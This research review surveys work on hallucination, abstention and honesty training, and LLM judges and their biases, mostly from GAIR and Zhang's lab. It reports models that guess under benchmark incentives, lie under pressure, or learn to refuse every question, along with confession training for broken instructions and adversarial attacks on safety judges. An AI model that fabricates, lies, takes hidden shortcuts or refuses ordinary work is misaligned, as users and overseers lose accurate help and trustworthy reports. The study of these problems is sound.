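"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a pretrained model will make up at least about 20 percent of birthdays, even if every statement in the data is true. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

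Later training could teach the model to refuse such questions, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and refusing scores 0, so guessing is better even when $p$ is only 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but a refusal may still score lower under its rubric than an answer with some invented details.

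They don't think that adding more tests for hallucination will fix this, because developers would still compete on the others. They propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is the same as $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which is a slip.) A model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.2.

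The OpenAI proposal states the target in the question, so a single model can do well at every level of caution by guessing when mistakes matter little and refusing when they matter a lot. This is an advantage over GAIR's method, which fixes one threshold during training, because a person writing a quiz and a person checking a drug dose need different amounts of caution from the same model.

Guessing is mathematically the best strategy on such tests, but showing that the tests cause models to guess would require evidence that developers train or select models for those scores. Recent results fit the argument. According to *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first among tested models in factual recall but only 15th in a measure of how often a model refuses or admits ignorance when it would otherwise be wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that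 sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude. It treats a slightly wrong date like a dangerous medical error, and has no category for an answer that is vague but true.

### Rewarding refusals directly

Much of the newer work replaces GAIR's written examples with reinforcement learning. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, refusals and errors. Nobody has to label questions as known or unknown beforehand, because the model can learn from the rewards which ones are worth answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can directly control the trade-off between answering more questions correctly and making fewer things up by changing the reward for "I don't know".

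That control can be hard to use. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Before this training, the model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered. Answering everything therefore breaks even at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.701}{1 - 0.701} \approx 2.34.$$

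Before training, the model refused 2 percent of new problems. After training with a quarter of the break-even penalty, it refused 1 to 3 percent, and with 80 percent of that penalty, it refused 3 percent. With four times the break-even penalty, it refused at least 99 percent, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

The largest penalty was about 9.4, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 90 percent. A model that could predict which problems it would solve would still have answered the ones it always solved. This model seems to have learned to treat all problems the same way, either answering them all or refusing them all. The experiment shows that a reward that in theory favours honesty can lead a model to refuse every question. It used a small model and one kind of question, so larger models may do better.

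#### Getting a model to report its own faults

A refusal is useful only before the model has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report afterwards when they broke an instruction or took an unintended shortcut. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, but a quarter of the time they trained it on a report about its own conduct instead.

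The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four of the researchers compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for the original misbehaviour. Because confessing doesn't reduce that reward, the model has less reason to hide what it did. The grader still has to recognize an honest confession, though. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, so the method is better suited to revealing broken rules than false beliefs.

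#### Reducing lies without further training

Researchers have had some success in reducing lying under pressure by changing a model's internals. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points, while adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), changing Llama-3.3-70B's activations while it wrote raised its MASK score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent. The gains were largest for facts the model already had and smaller for invented statistics.

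*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes editing a small share of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When a prompt ordered it to lie, the unedited model stated a clear falsehood in 68.4 percent of cases and the edited one in 8.3 percent. Correct answers rose from 32 to 92 percent. An equally large random edit barely helped, which suggests that the improvement depended on the specific edit, not just its size. The approach was much less effective on Gemma-3-4B, whose lying rate in a related test fell by only 4.5 percentage points from 34.4 percent.

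These changes work because the model already has the correct answer and something in the prompt stops it from giving it. None of them improves the model's knowledge of its own limits.

### Does the model learn its limits or a habit of refusing?

GAIR's method treats correct answers as evidence of knowledge. This is fairly safe for open-ended trivia, because a model is unlikely to guess a novelist's name correctly. But the method fails badly on yes-or-no questions, because a model guessing at random ten times would be right at least once 99.9 percent of the time, and nearly every question would count as known at the 0.1 threshold. With four options, random guessing would still pass 94 percent of the time. Using the method on multiple-choice questions would require a much higher threshold.

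The opposite error is harder to fix. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer in all ten attempts. GAIR's procedure labels the question as unknown and teaches the model to say "I don't know". By the definition in MASK, however, the model firmly holds a false belief. It may have no internal signal that distinguishes this question from one it answers correctly. Training could then only teach it to refuse that question or similar ones.

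A model's knowledge boundary also depends on whether it reasons before answering and how the prompt is worded. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and reliably found one. If a developer trained a model to refuse such questions and then gave it time to reason, it would refuse many questions it could now answer. Small changes in a prompt can have similar effects, as the Tongji researchers found when they replaced "Answers" with "ANSWERS".

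The boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know can shift between attempts, even with the same prompt. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent. Expected accuracy handles this variation better than a single attempt does, but ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gets a question right 10 percent of the time, all ten samples will be wrong in about 35 percent of trials, and the question will then count as unknown.

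A model may also learn to hedge in ways that don't reflect how likely it is to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often language models hedge without being asked to. They hedged in only 24.7 percent of wrong answers, compared with 11.1 percent of correct ones. Hedging distinguished the two only slightly better than chance (0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context, only 27 mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

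In *Alignment for Honesty*, the model trained to state its confidence in words refused 51 percent of the unknown questions in Non-AmbigQA and 14 percent of the known ones, so its refusals clearly depended on the question. The high refusal rates on questions about papers from 2023 are weaker evidence that a model recognizes what it does not know, since it could learn to refuse anything that looks like a question about a recent paper. Even on Non-AmbigQA, the model might rely on surface features that are common in hard questions, such as rare names.

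A more direct test would change what the model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could pick 200 questions that a trained model refuses, train it on ordinary documents that contain the answers to half of them, and ask all 200 again. A model that tracks its own knowledge should start answering the first half and keep refusing the second, while a model that has learned which questions look difficult would keep refusing both.

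## Can a model judge other models, and who checks the judge?

No answer key exists for a travel plan or a letter of condolence. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when many different answers would be good. People can judge these answers, but human grading is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning requires a grade for every answer the model writes.

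Developers therefore often use one language model to grade another. Much of the evidence on GAIR's other work depends on such grades. For example, ChatGPT rated answers in LIMA's smaller experiments, and GPT-4 checked whether honesty training had made a model less helpful.

### A number or a written verdict

The usual grader in reinforcement learning is a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers where people chose the better one, so that

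$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Scores of 4.8 and 4.7 mean that people would choose A about 52 percent of the time.

A generative judge gives written reasons with its verdict, while a reward model gives only a score. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One answer is correct, and the other is better presented but puts 9.11 first. A reward model gives the correct answer 4.8 and the wrong one 4.7. An ordinary generative judge picks the wrong answer and praises its accuracy. The reward model does better in this example, but a person reading the generative judge's reasons could spot the mistake. A developer can also give a written critique to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise.

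### Auto-J

In 2023 most people who wanted a generative judge used GPT-4, which was expensive and could change without notice. Li, Sun and colleagues trained an open alternative, Auto-J, from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, 2024).

The researchers defined 58 scenarios, such as writing emails or code, and wrote 332 criteria for judging them. A plan, for instance, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough. They took pairs of answers from public datasets that recorded which answer people preferred, sorted them by scenario, and had GPT-4 compare each pair using the relevant criteria. They discarded GPT-4's judgment if it disagreed with the human choice. They kept at most 100 comparisons per scenario, for a total of 3,436.

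Auto-J can also grade a single answer. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote two critiques of each of 960 answers, one with the criteria and one without, then combined them and added a rating. The researchers included critiques written without the criteria because GPT-4 followed the criteria too rigidly when it had them and missed details specific to the answer.

Auto-J's own prompts leave out the criteria because early versions given the criteria often just paraphrased them. The final model therefore had to learn from GPT-4's judgments what matters in each scenario.

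Judges often favour an answer because of its position. To reduce this bias, Li and colleagues trained Auto-J on every pair in both orders. They also tested each judge in both orders, and counted agreement only if both verdicts matched the human choice. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of consistent verdicts that matched the human choice.

| Judge | Agreed with people | Consistent in both orders | Consistent verdicts that matched people |
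|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.9% | 85.9% | 72% |
| Auto-J | 54.8% | 83.4% | 66% |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 45.9% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Claude 2 | 42.4% | 63.1% | 67% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 29.0% | 47.8% | 61% |

People labeled 373 of the 1,392 test pairs as ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score 26.8 percent. Auto-J's base model scored barely higher, so the improvement from training on a few thousand examples is impressive. But Auto-J leads ChatGPT because it more often gives the same verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. When ChatGPT's verdict was the same in both orders, it agreed with people slightly more often than Auto-J did, though those pairs may have been easier.

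Writing reasons did not make Auto-J's verdicts more accurate. Li and colleagues trained one version to give only a verdict and another to return a number, like a reward model. These agreed with people 55.0 and 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for Auto-J, which writes critiques. The benefit of the critiques must therefore come from their usefulness to people or other models.

Human judges preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's in 46.1 percent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 36.2 percent; the rest were ties. But one critique that the researchers present as a success has obvious faults. It says a recipe for grilled salmon lacks specific cooking times, then quotes the recipe's "5-7 minutes". It also says the recipe doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done, although the recipe says to cook it until it flakes easily with a fork.

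### Scoring a critique claim by claim

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) developed MetaCritique, a way to catch such faults. It breaks a critique into atomic information units, the smallest claims that make sense by themselves. It then measures precision, the share of these claims that are true, and recall, the share of a reference critique's points that the critique covers.

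Suppose a critique of a news summary makes five claims: the summary omits the date, gives the wrong death toll, names the wrong minister, leaves out the cause and runs too long. The minister's name turns out to be right, so 4 of the 5 claims are correct and precision is 0.80. The reference critique makes six points, and the critique covers three of them, so recall is 0.50. The overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} \approx 0.62.$$

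The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average would be, so a critique that makes one safe claim and ignores everything else will score badly.

In the main version, GPT-4 does every step. It writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique, splits this critique and the one being judged into claims, and decides whether each claim is true or covered. Without the reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy in checking claims fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

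To test the method, the researchers had graduate students label the claims in 300 critiques of 100 answers. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 85 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as another student's did. The F1 scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for those written by models. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

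These correlations overstate how closely MetaCritique matches human opinion, because the human scores used GPT-4's reference critiques and lists of claims. The students replaced GPT-4 only in the last step. If GPT-4 overlooks a serious fault in an answer, a critique that finds it gets no credit for recall in either score. People rated the references about 6.6 out of 7, so they were probably good on the whole, but a high rating doesn't rule out important omissions.

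A more independent test used the critiques to improve answers. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, following a different critique each time. Both GPT-4 and human judges tended to prefer the revision based on the critique that MetaCritique had scored higher.

The reference critiques also favour a thorough style, since they contained 7.0 claims on average, compared with 3.3 in critiques written by people. Auto-J had a higher average F1 score than people (71.1 compared with 64.0 percent), even though its precision was lower (76.4 compared with 83.2 percent). GPT-4 classed about a quarter of Auto-J's claims as false. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where two good critiques may have little in common.

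### Judging safety and reasoning

GAIR used the same scoring method to train a safety judge in *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The team started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 19,030 examples in English and Chinese. People provided or checked the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and larger models wrote critiques to explain them.

The researchers then improved the critiques in rounds. They trained two versions of the judge and compared their critiques on 300 examples, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check the claims. They then trained a new version to imitate the better version's critiques and avoid the other's, and repeated the process until they had five versions. Unlike in MetaCritique, people wrote the reference critiques, so the standard for what a good critique should cover didn't come from a model.

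Safety-J averaged 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 78.8 percent for its closest rival, the 14-billion-parameter judge ShieldLM. Most of this lead comes from one test set that Liu and colleagues built themselves, where Safety-J beat the best rival by 11.9 points. On the four other sets, its margin over the best rival ranged from −0.2 to +2.4 points.

The critiques did help correct answers. People judged 42 of 100 answers by another Qwen model to be safe. After that model revised its answers using Safety-J's critiques, 78 were safe, compared with 51 using ShieldLM's. Critiques from the first version of Safety-J led to 61 safe answers, which suggests that the later rounds of training helped.

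Safety-J gives its verdict before its critique. When the researchers reversed the order, accuracy fell on every test set, by as much as 6.2 points. Because the model writes the critique after it has decided, the critique may not reflect what led to the verdict. Training on critiques still helped, since removing them reduced accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

Liu and colleagues considered attacks on the judge less of a concern because developers control its prompts, but users can still influence the text it judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a newer Chinese benchmark, found that adversarial rewording exposes weaknesses in safety judges.

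#### Right answers from wrong steps

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReasonEval, which grades each step of a mathematical solution. It replaces the underlying model's text output with the probabilities that the step is correct and useful, correct but unhelpful, or wrong, so it isn't a generative judge. A step's validity is the sum of the first two probabilities, and its redundancy is the second.

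A solution's validity score is the lowest among its steps, because one bad step can invalidate a proof. If three steps have validity scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the solution scores 0.20. A solution's redundancy score is the highest among its steps.

People had labelled about 800,000 steps in the training data. Xia and colleagues tested the evaluator on 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, 83 of them through a faulty step. The best version, with 34 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 79.6 percent at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, compared with 73.2 percent for GPT-4. It was much worse at detecting redundant steps.

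Checking only final answers can mislead. WizardMath-70B solved 18.7 percent of a set of competition problems, and a newer 7-billion-parameter version solved 31.0 percent. Yet ReasonEval found faulty steps in about the same share of their solutions with correct final answers, 16.5 and 16.7 percent. These rates depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose partly by comparing its results with human checks of two other models, so the exact rates are less certain than their similarity.

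### Judges that learn to reason

Auto-J learned to imitate GPT-4's judgments. Many newer judges are trained with reinforcement learning instead. They write out their reasoning before the verdict and are rewarded when the verdict is correct. *J1* (2025) reports that this works better than supervised fine-tuning and that its judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini.

Huang and colleagues started with only 707 difficult and varied comparisons, for which DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning. They were applying the less-is-more hypothesis to judging, and cite LIMO and s1 as precedents. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these examples raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, from 68.8 to 76.5 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1 percent.

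Simply telling the untrained Llama model to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 68.8 to 58.8 percent. This fits GAIR's finding that verdicts from Auto-J and Safety-J were no more accurate when the reasons came first. The benefit seems to come from rewarding reasoning that leads to the right verdict. Even then, a reward model trained from the same Llama model on the same preference data scored 83.9 percent, almost as high as the reasoning judge. With a Qwen model, the reasoning judge had a clearer advantage, at 85.3 percent compared with 77.3 percent.

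The judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers by writing and running code to verify calculations. With 8 billion parameters, it reached 96 percent of Claude Opus 4's performance at choosing the best answer from a list. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges to compare computer programs. It needs no examples of good reasoning because a rule can check whether the judge chose correctly.

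#### Are GAIR's judges still competitive?

Auto-J almost certainly isn't competitive with these judges. Huang and colleagues used its test pairs but didn't test Auto-J. JudgeLM-33B, a larger judge from the same year that they did test, agreed with people on 45.3 percent of those pairs. GPT-4o agreed on 69.8 percent, their own 32-billion-parameter judge on 75.8 percent, and CompassJudger-32B on 80.7 percent. The 54.8 percent originally reported for Auto-J may not be directly comparable, because the two teams may have treated ties and changes in answer order differently. The latest news on the project's page, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), is from January 2024.

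Judges from that period often learned to recognize good style better than correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other wrong. All but one family of the fine-tuned judges it tested did worse than random guessing, and the best judge in that family scored only 57.4 percent.

ReasonEval has lasted better, at least as a measuring tool. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval to check whether shorter reasoning was still valid. In the newer approach, used in *StepWiser* (2025), the judge writes out its reasoning about each step before labelling it.

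### Order, length and a familiar style

Position bias is the easiest common bias to measure, because it only requires swapping the answers and asking again. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. *J4R* (2025) found that even judges trained with reinforcement learning changed their verdicts on difficult pairs, and proposed a training method to prevent this. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one fine-tuned judge had an instability score of 0.245 on the easier test, less than half its base model's 0.530. JudgeLRM-3B, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, scored 0.515.

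Judges also tend to favour long answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read both images and text, and found them even more vulnerable to this bias than to position bias. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so ignoring length completely would also be a mistake. One way to test for the bias is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether its grade rises.

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answers may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge chooses its own answers in 70 percent of comparisons and people choose them in 60 percent. Only the extra 10 points suggest bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's shifts the verdict.

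A judge can also learn another model's preferences. Auto-J's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.39 for the reward model that Li and colleagues trained for comparison. Yet Auto-J and the reward model agreed with people about equally often. Training on GPT-4's critiques and ratings apparently moved Auto-J's judgments closer to GPT-4's but not to people's. GPT-4's judgments are therefore weak evidence that Auto-J is a good judge.

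GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to ChatGPT's in 73.7 percent of comparisons, but people preferred them in only 50.4 percent and called 31.0 percent ties. Li and colleagues suggest that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques led GPT-4 to give less weight to their content.

### Who checks the last judge?

If a second model checks the judge, someone still has to check the second model, and so on. Adding another model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the others.

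In *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?*, Chern, Chern and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce human checking by having models debate. In their system, ScaleEval, three models independently choose the better of two answers and explain why. They then read one another's reasons and either keep or change their verdicts. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads the discussion and decides. The resulting verdicts serve as the standard for testing other judges.

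The researchers compared these verdicts with those of human experts in 12 settings, each with 30 pairs of answers. Agreement ranged from 60 to 87 percent and was highest in mathematics and coding. When GPT-4 Turbo, one of the debaters, judged alone, it agreed with the experts less often than these verdicts did in 11 of the 12 settings. Some of the higher agreement may come from the person who decides the disputed cases rather than from the debate.

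Chern and colleagues then used ScaleEval to test four judges. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with its verdicts 78.0 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 62.9 percent, Auto-J 61.9 percent and Claude 2 60.7 percent. Only Auto-J hadn't taken part in the debates, so the comparison was biased against it. Its agreement was lowest, at 35 percent, on the helpfulness of mathematical answers.

Debate can also miss errors that the models share. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8 percent of cases. If they make the same errors, all three will be wrong in 20 percent of cases, and no person will review those verdicts because the judges agree. Models that learned from similar text, or from one another's outputs, are likely to be somewhere in between. A person could review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to help estimate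 how many are wrong.

#### Human samples and objective checks

People usually check a judge model by grading a sample themselves and measuring how well the judge agrees. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce AI research, people graded attempts at five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini matched their grades with an F1 score of 0.83, at $66 per paper. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to test whether a model followed written principles, and 162 hired people checked the judge. Like the judge, they preferred the trained model in every comparison, but the results suggested that the judge was slightly biased.

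Some of a judge model's agreement with people can be due to chance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching, the best judge agreed with people on 91.1 percent of 875 yes-or-no criteria. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.746. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65 percent agreement, probably because most criteria had the same answer.

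Running a program or checking a proof can show whether a judge was right without relying on anyone's opinion, and reinforcement learning can use such objective checks to reward correct verdicts. But judges are used mainly because many tasks have no such check. A judge trained on mathematics and code may not be as good at deciding whether advice is manipulative.

Having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts has limits too. People may overlook a subtle error in a long proof or a large program, and a small sample can miss rare failures. If a judge passes one dangerous answer in 500 as safe, a sample of 100 dangerous answers will contain no such mistake about 82 percent of the time. Researchers can partly address these limits by planting faults in otherwise good answers and counting how many the judge finds. They then know the correct verdict without trusting another judge, although they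 can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

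## How have researchers outside China received this work?

Zhang's lab has published steadily at leading conferences, but there is little sign that people with no connection to the lab use its methods. Outside groups have trained and tested models with GAIR's data, and a 2024 survey counted GAIR among China's main AI safety groups.

### Conference papers and a seminar in Seoul

Major international machine-learning conferences, which select papers by peer review, have accepted many from Zhang's lab. On April 30, 2026, a presenter at Seoul National University's IDEA Lab reviewed the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues, and the slides list eight papers that Zhang's lab published from 2021 to 2024. Three appeared at ICML, two at AAAI, and one each at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS. The list omits at least one paper from that period, on baseline values, which appeared at ICLR in 2023. AAAI published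 another paper in 2025, in which Ren and colleagues tracked interactions through training.

Reviewers can accept a paper as new and sound enough to present without agreeing with the lab's broader claim that networks encode symbolic concepts. Li and Zhang examined that claim in their ICML paper and wrote in the abstract that their findings were only "partially aligned with human intuition".

The Seoul presentation also shows the work being taught, on a small scale, outside China. In ten slides, the presenter defined an interaction, listed the properties it should have to count as a concept, and explained the proof's three assumptions and the reasons for them. A note in Korean explains that sparsity matters because it lets people interpret interactions as "symbolic primitives". The slides end with the bound on the number of interactions and don't discuss the proof's gaps or the cases where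 sparsity fails. This one seminar suggests some interest in the work, but reviewing a paper takes much less commitment than using its method.

GAIR has also published at leading conferences, including NeurIPS, which accepted *Alignment for Honesty* in 2024. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI looked at the careers of senior safety researchers. GAIR was one of eight groups with at least one senior author who had a best-paper award or nomination from a top conference, or a place in the top 2 percent of a citation ranking by Stanford researchers. Concordia acknowledges that these measures are incomplete and slow to reflect recent work. They also cover whole careers, so they are weak evidence of how people received GAIR's safety papers.

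### Co-authors abroad

Both labs have collaborators from their leaders' time in the United States. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, where Liu was a postdoc, co-wrote *Alignment for Honesty* and the paper that introduced ScaleEval, GAIR's system for testing judges through debate.

Zhang's 2025 AAAI paper has two co-authors at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he was a postdoc. One of them, Ying Nian Wu, had worked with him on the 2018 image-recognition papers. A third co-author, Jiyu Liu, did the work in Shanghai but had moved to Dartmouth College by the time the paper appeared. The first-principles paper by Zhou and colleagues lists only addresses at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

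These partnerships have given both labs experienced colleagues abroad. They are weaker evidence of wider interest, because they grew out of existing relationships.

### Who cites the interaction papers?

The clearest outside citations come from the University of California researchers who developed SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods for finding interactions in long inputs. The SPEX paper (Kang et al.) cites three papers from Zhang's lab, and the ProxySPEX paper (Butler et al.) cites four. All six ProxySPEX authors also co-wrote the SPEX paper, so these citations come from a single outside group.

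The California researchers cite the lab mainly to support their assumption that only a few interactions matter. Butler and colleagues write that the 2024 proof shows transformers, the networks behind most language models, have sparse spectra, meaning few large Fourier coefficients. But the proof is about AND interactions, and a single AND interaction can become many Fourier terms. Fifty interactions of at most three inputs would produce no more than 400 terms, while a single interaction among ten inputs would produce 1,024. So the claim requires that there be few interactions and that each involve few inputs. The lab's experiments suggest this is often true, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

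Neither California paper compares its method with the lab's procedure for extracting AND and OR interactions. Kang and colleagues compare SPEX with LIME and SHAP, which give each input a single number, and with other measures such as Faith-Shapley and the Shapley-Taylor index. Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with SPEX and a simple linear method. Both groups use the lab's work as a reason to expect sparse interactions.

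Most other follow-up research comes from people who have worked with Zhang. All four of the 2026 language-model studies described earlier came from his lab or from a group that includes his former co-author Wen Shen, though this is a small sample.

The lab's own papers give a similar impression. In their AAAI paper, Ren and colleagues describe an interaction-based theory of "about 20 papers" and refer readers to the lab's own work for a survey. They also write that several earlier studies considered explaining learning to be the last piece of the puzzle and a challenge that had held back the field for years. Zhang co-wrote all five studies they cite for this. Self-citation is normal in a long research program because later papers build on earlier definitions, but it means that the number of papers, or a citation total that includes the lab's own, would overstate interest from other groups.

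Several other groups have responded to LIMO, GAIR's project on mathematical reasoning with few examples. Huang and colleagues cited it as a precedent for training a judge on a small dataset, and other researchers have tested GAIR's data.

### Use of methods, data and models

Butler and colleagues have made one direct addition to the lab's mathematics. They derived a formula that turns Fourier coefficients into the OR interactions that Li and Zhang had defined in 2023. If $F(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of a set $S$, the OR interaction of a non-empty set $T$ is

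$$I_{\text{or}}(T) = -(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S \supseteq T}(-1)^{|S|}F(S).$$

In the earlier two-word example, the scores were 0 with both words masked, 1 and 0.5 with only one word visible, and 3 with both visible. The Fourier coefficient of the pair is $(0 - 1 - 0.5 + 3)/4 = 0.375$. Multiplying by −4 gives −1.5, the same OR effect that the lab's formula gives.

With this formula, a researcher could run ProxySPEX on a text far too long for the lab's method and then convert the result into OR interactions. However, the conversion uses only OR interactions to describe the whole score, so reproducing the lab's current mix of AND and OR interactions would take another step. The formula is only one of ten conversions that Butler and colleagues list, and their own experiments use Fourier coefficients.

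Other groups have used GAIR's work more directly. Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta trained a model on LIMO's examples, Sun and colleagues at Berkeley tested LIMO against their own models, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* used GAIR's step grader, ReasonEval.

Groups at Meta and Berkeley both considered LIMO important enough to test. Using a dataset doesn't imply agreement with the theory behind it, though, and both groups' results count against parts of GAIR's account.

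LIMA has also attracted a lot of follow-up work, including attempts to make its main hypothesis precise. That attention shouldn't count as interest in GAIR, because Meta led the project.

### Treatment as AI safety research

Concordia's 2024 report classified GAIR as one of 11 key Chinese research groups in AI safety. Concordia collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 on the safety of frontier AI, mainly large general-purpose models. A group made the list if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, on at least three of those papers. GAIR probably qualified through its work on honesty and judge models from that period.

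GAIR seems to have been on Concordia's October 2023 list of 13 groups too, since it wasn't among the four that Concordia added later. Concordia's chief executive shared the 2023 edition of the report at the UK AI Safety Summit, and the organization briefed Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, among others, on its contents. People at influential foreign institutions therefore had a chance to learn of GAIR as a safety group, although this doesn't show that they read its papers.

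The classification is now more than two years old, and GAIR has since turned mostly to building agents. In July 2026, Concordia AI announced a new edition of the report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter's headlines that autumn were mainly about regulation, talks between China and the United States, and companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. University labs may now have to compete with these subjects for foreign readers' attention.

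Concordia's 2024 report gives two examples of interpretability research and doesn't discuss Zhang's interaction work alongside them. In one, researchers at Peking University decoded what language models represent about people's beliefs. In the other, a group led by Yi Ma at the University of Hong Kong was designing a transformer-like network meant to be fully interpretable.

Concordia's selection rules may explain the omission. Concordia included only papers on frontier models and acknowledged that this excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller ones. At the time, most of Zhang's experiments used small networks for images, text and tables, and much of the lab's work on language models came later. The omission therefore doesn't show that Concordia considered the work irrelevant to safety.

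Huiqi Deng, Zhang's former co-author, presented the approach to an AI safety audience at least once, in 2025. The California researchers, by contrast, cite the lab in papers about explaining and debugging models. Butler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis made with a model's help. This is a safety concern in the broad sense, but it is not closely related to deception or loss of control.

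Sustained discussion of Zhang's interaction papers on safety forums such as LessWrong is hard to find. By comparison, Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority drew a detailed reply from Sam Marks. Safety researchers may not know Zhang's papers, or may consider them part of a different field, so the lack of visible discussion isn't evidence that they have rejected interactions.

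### Why has attention been uneven?

Researchers outside the lab seldom use its method, and the best-supported explanation is the amount of computation it requires. Kang and colleagues wanted to study texts with hundreds of inputs, far more than the method's exact form can handle. They also write that the way AND interactions amplify noise "limits practicality". Their reasons carry weight because they share the lab's interest in sparse interactions but chose different mathematics. However, the amount of computation doesn't explain why researchers would avoid citing or discussing the theory.

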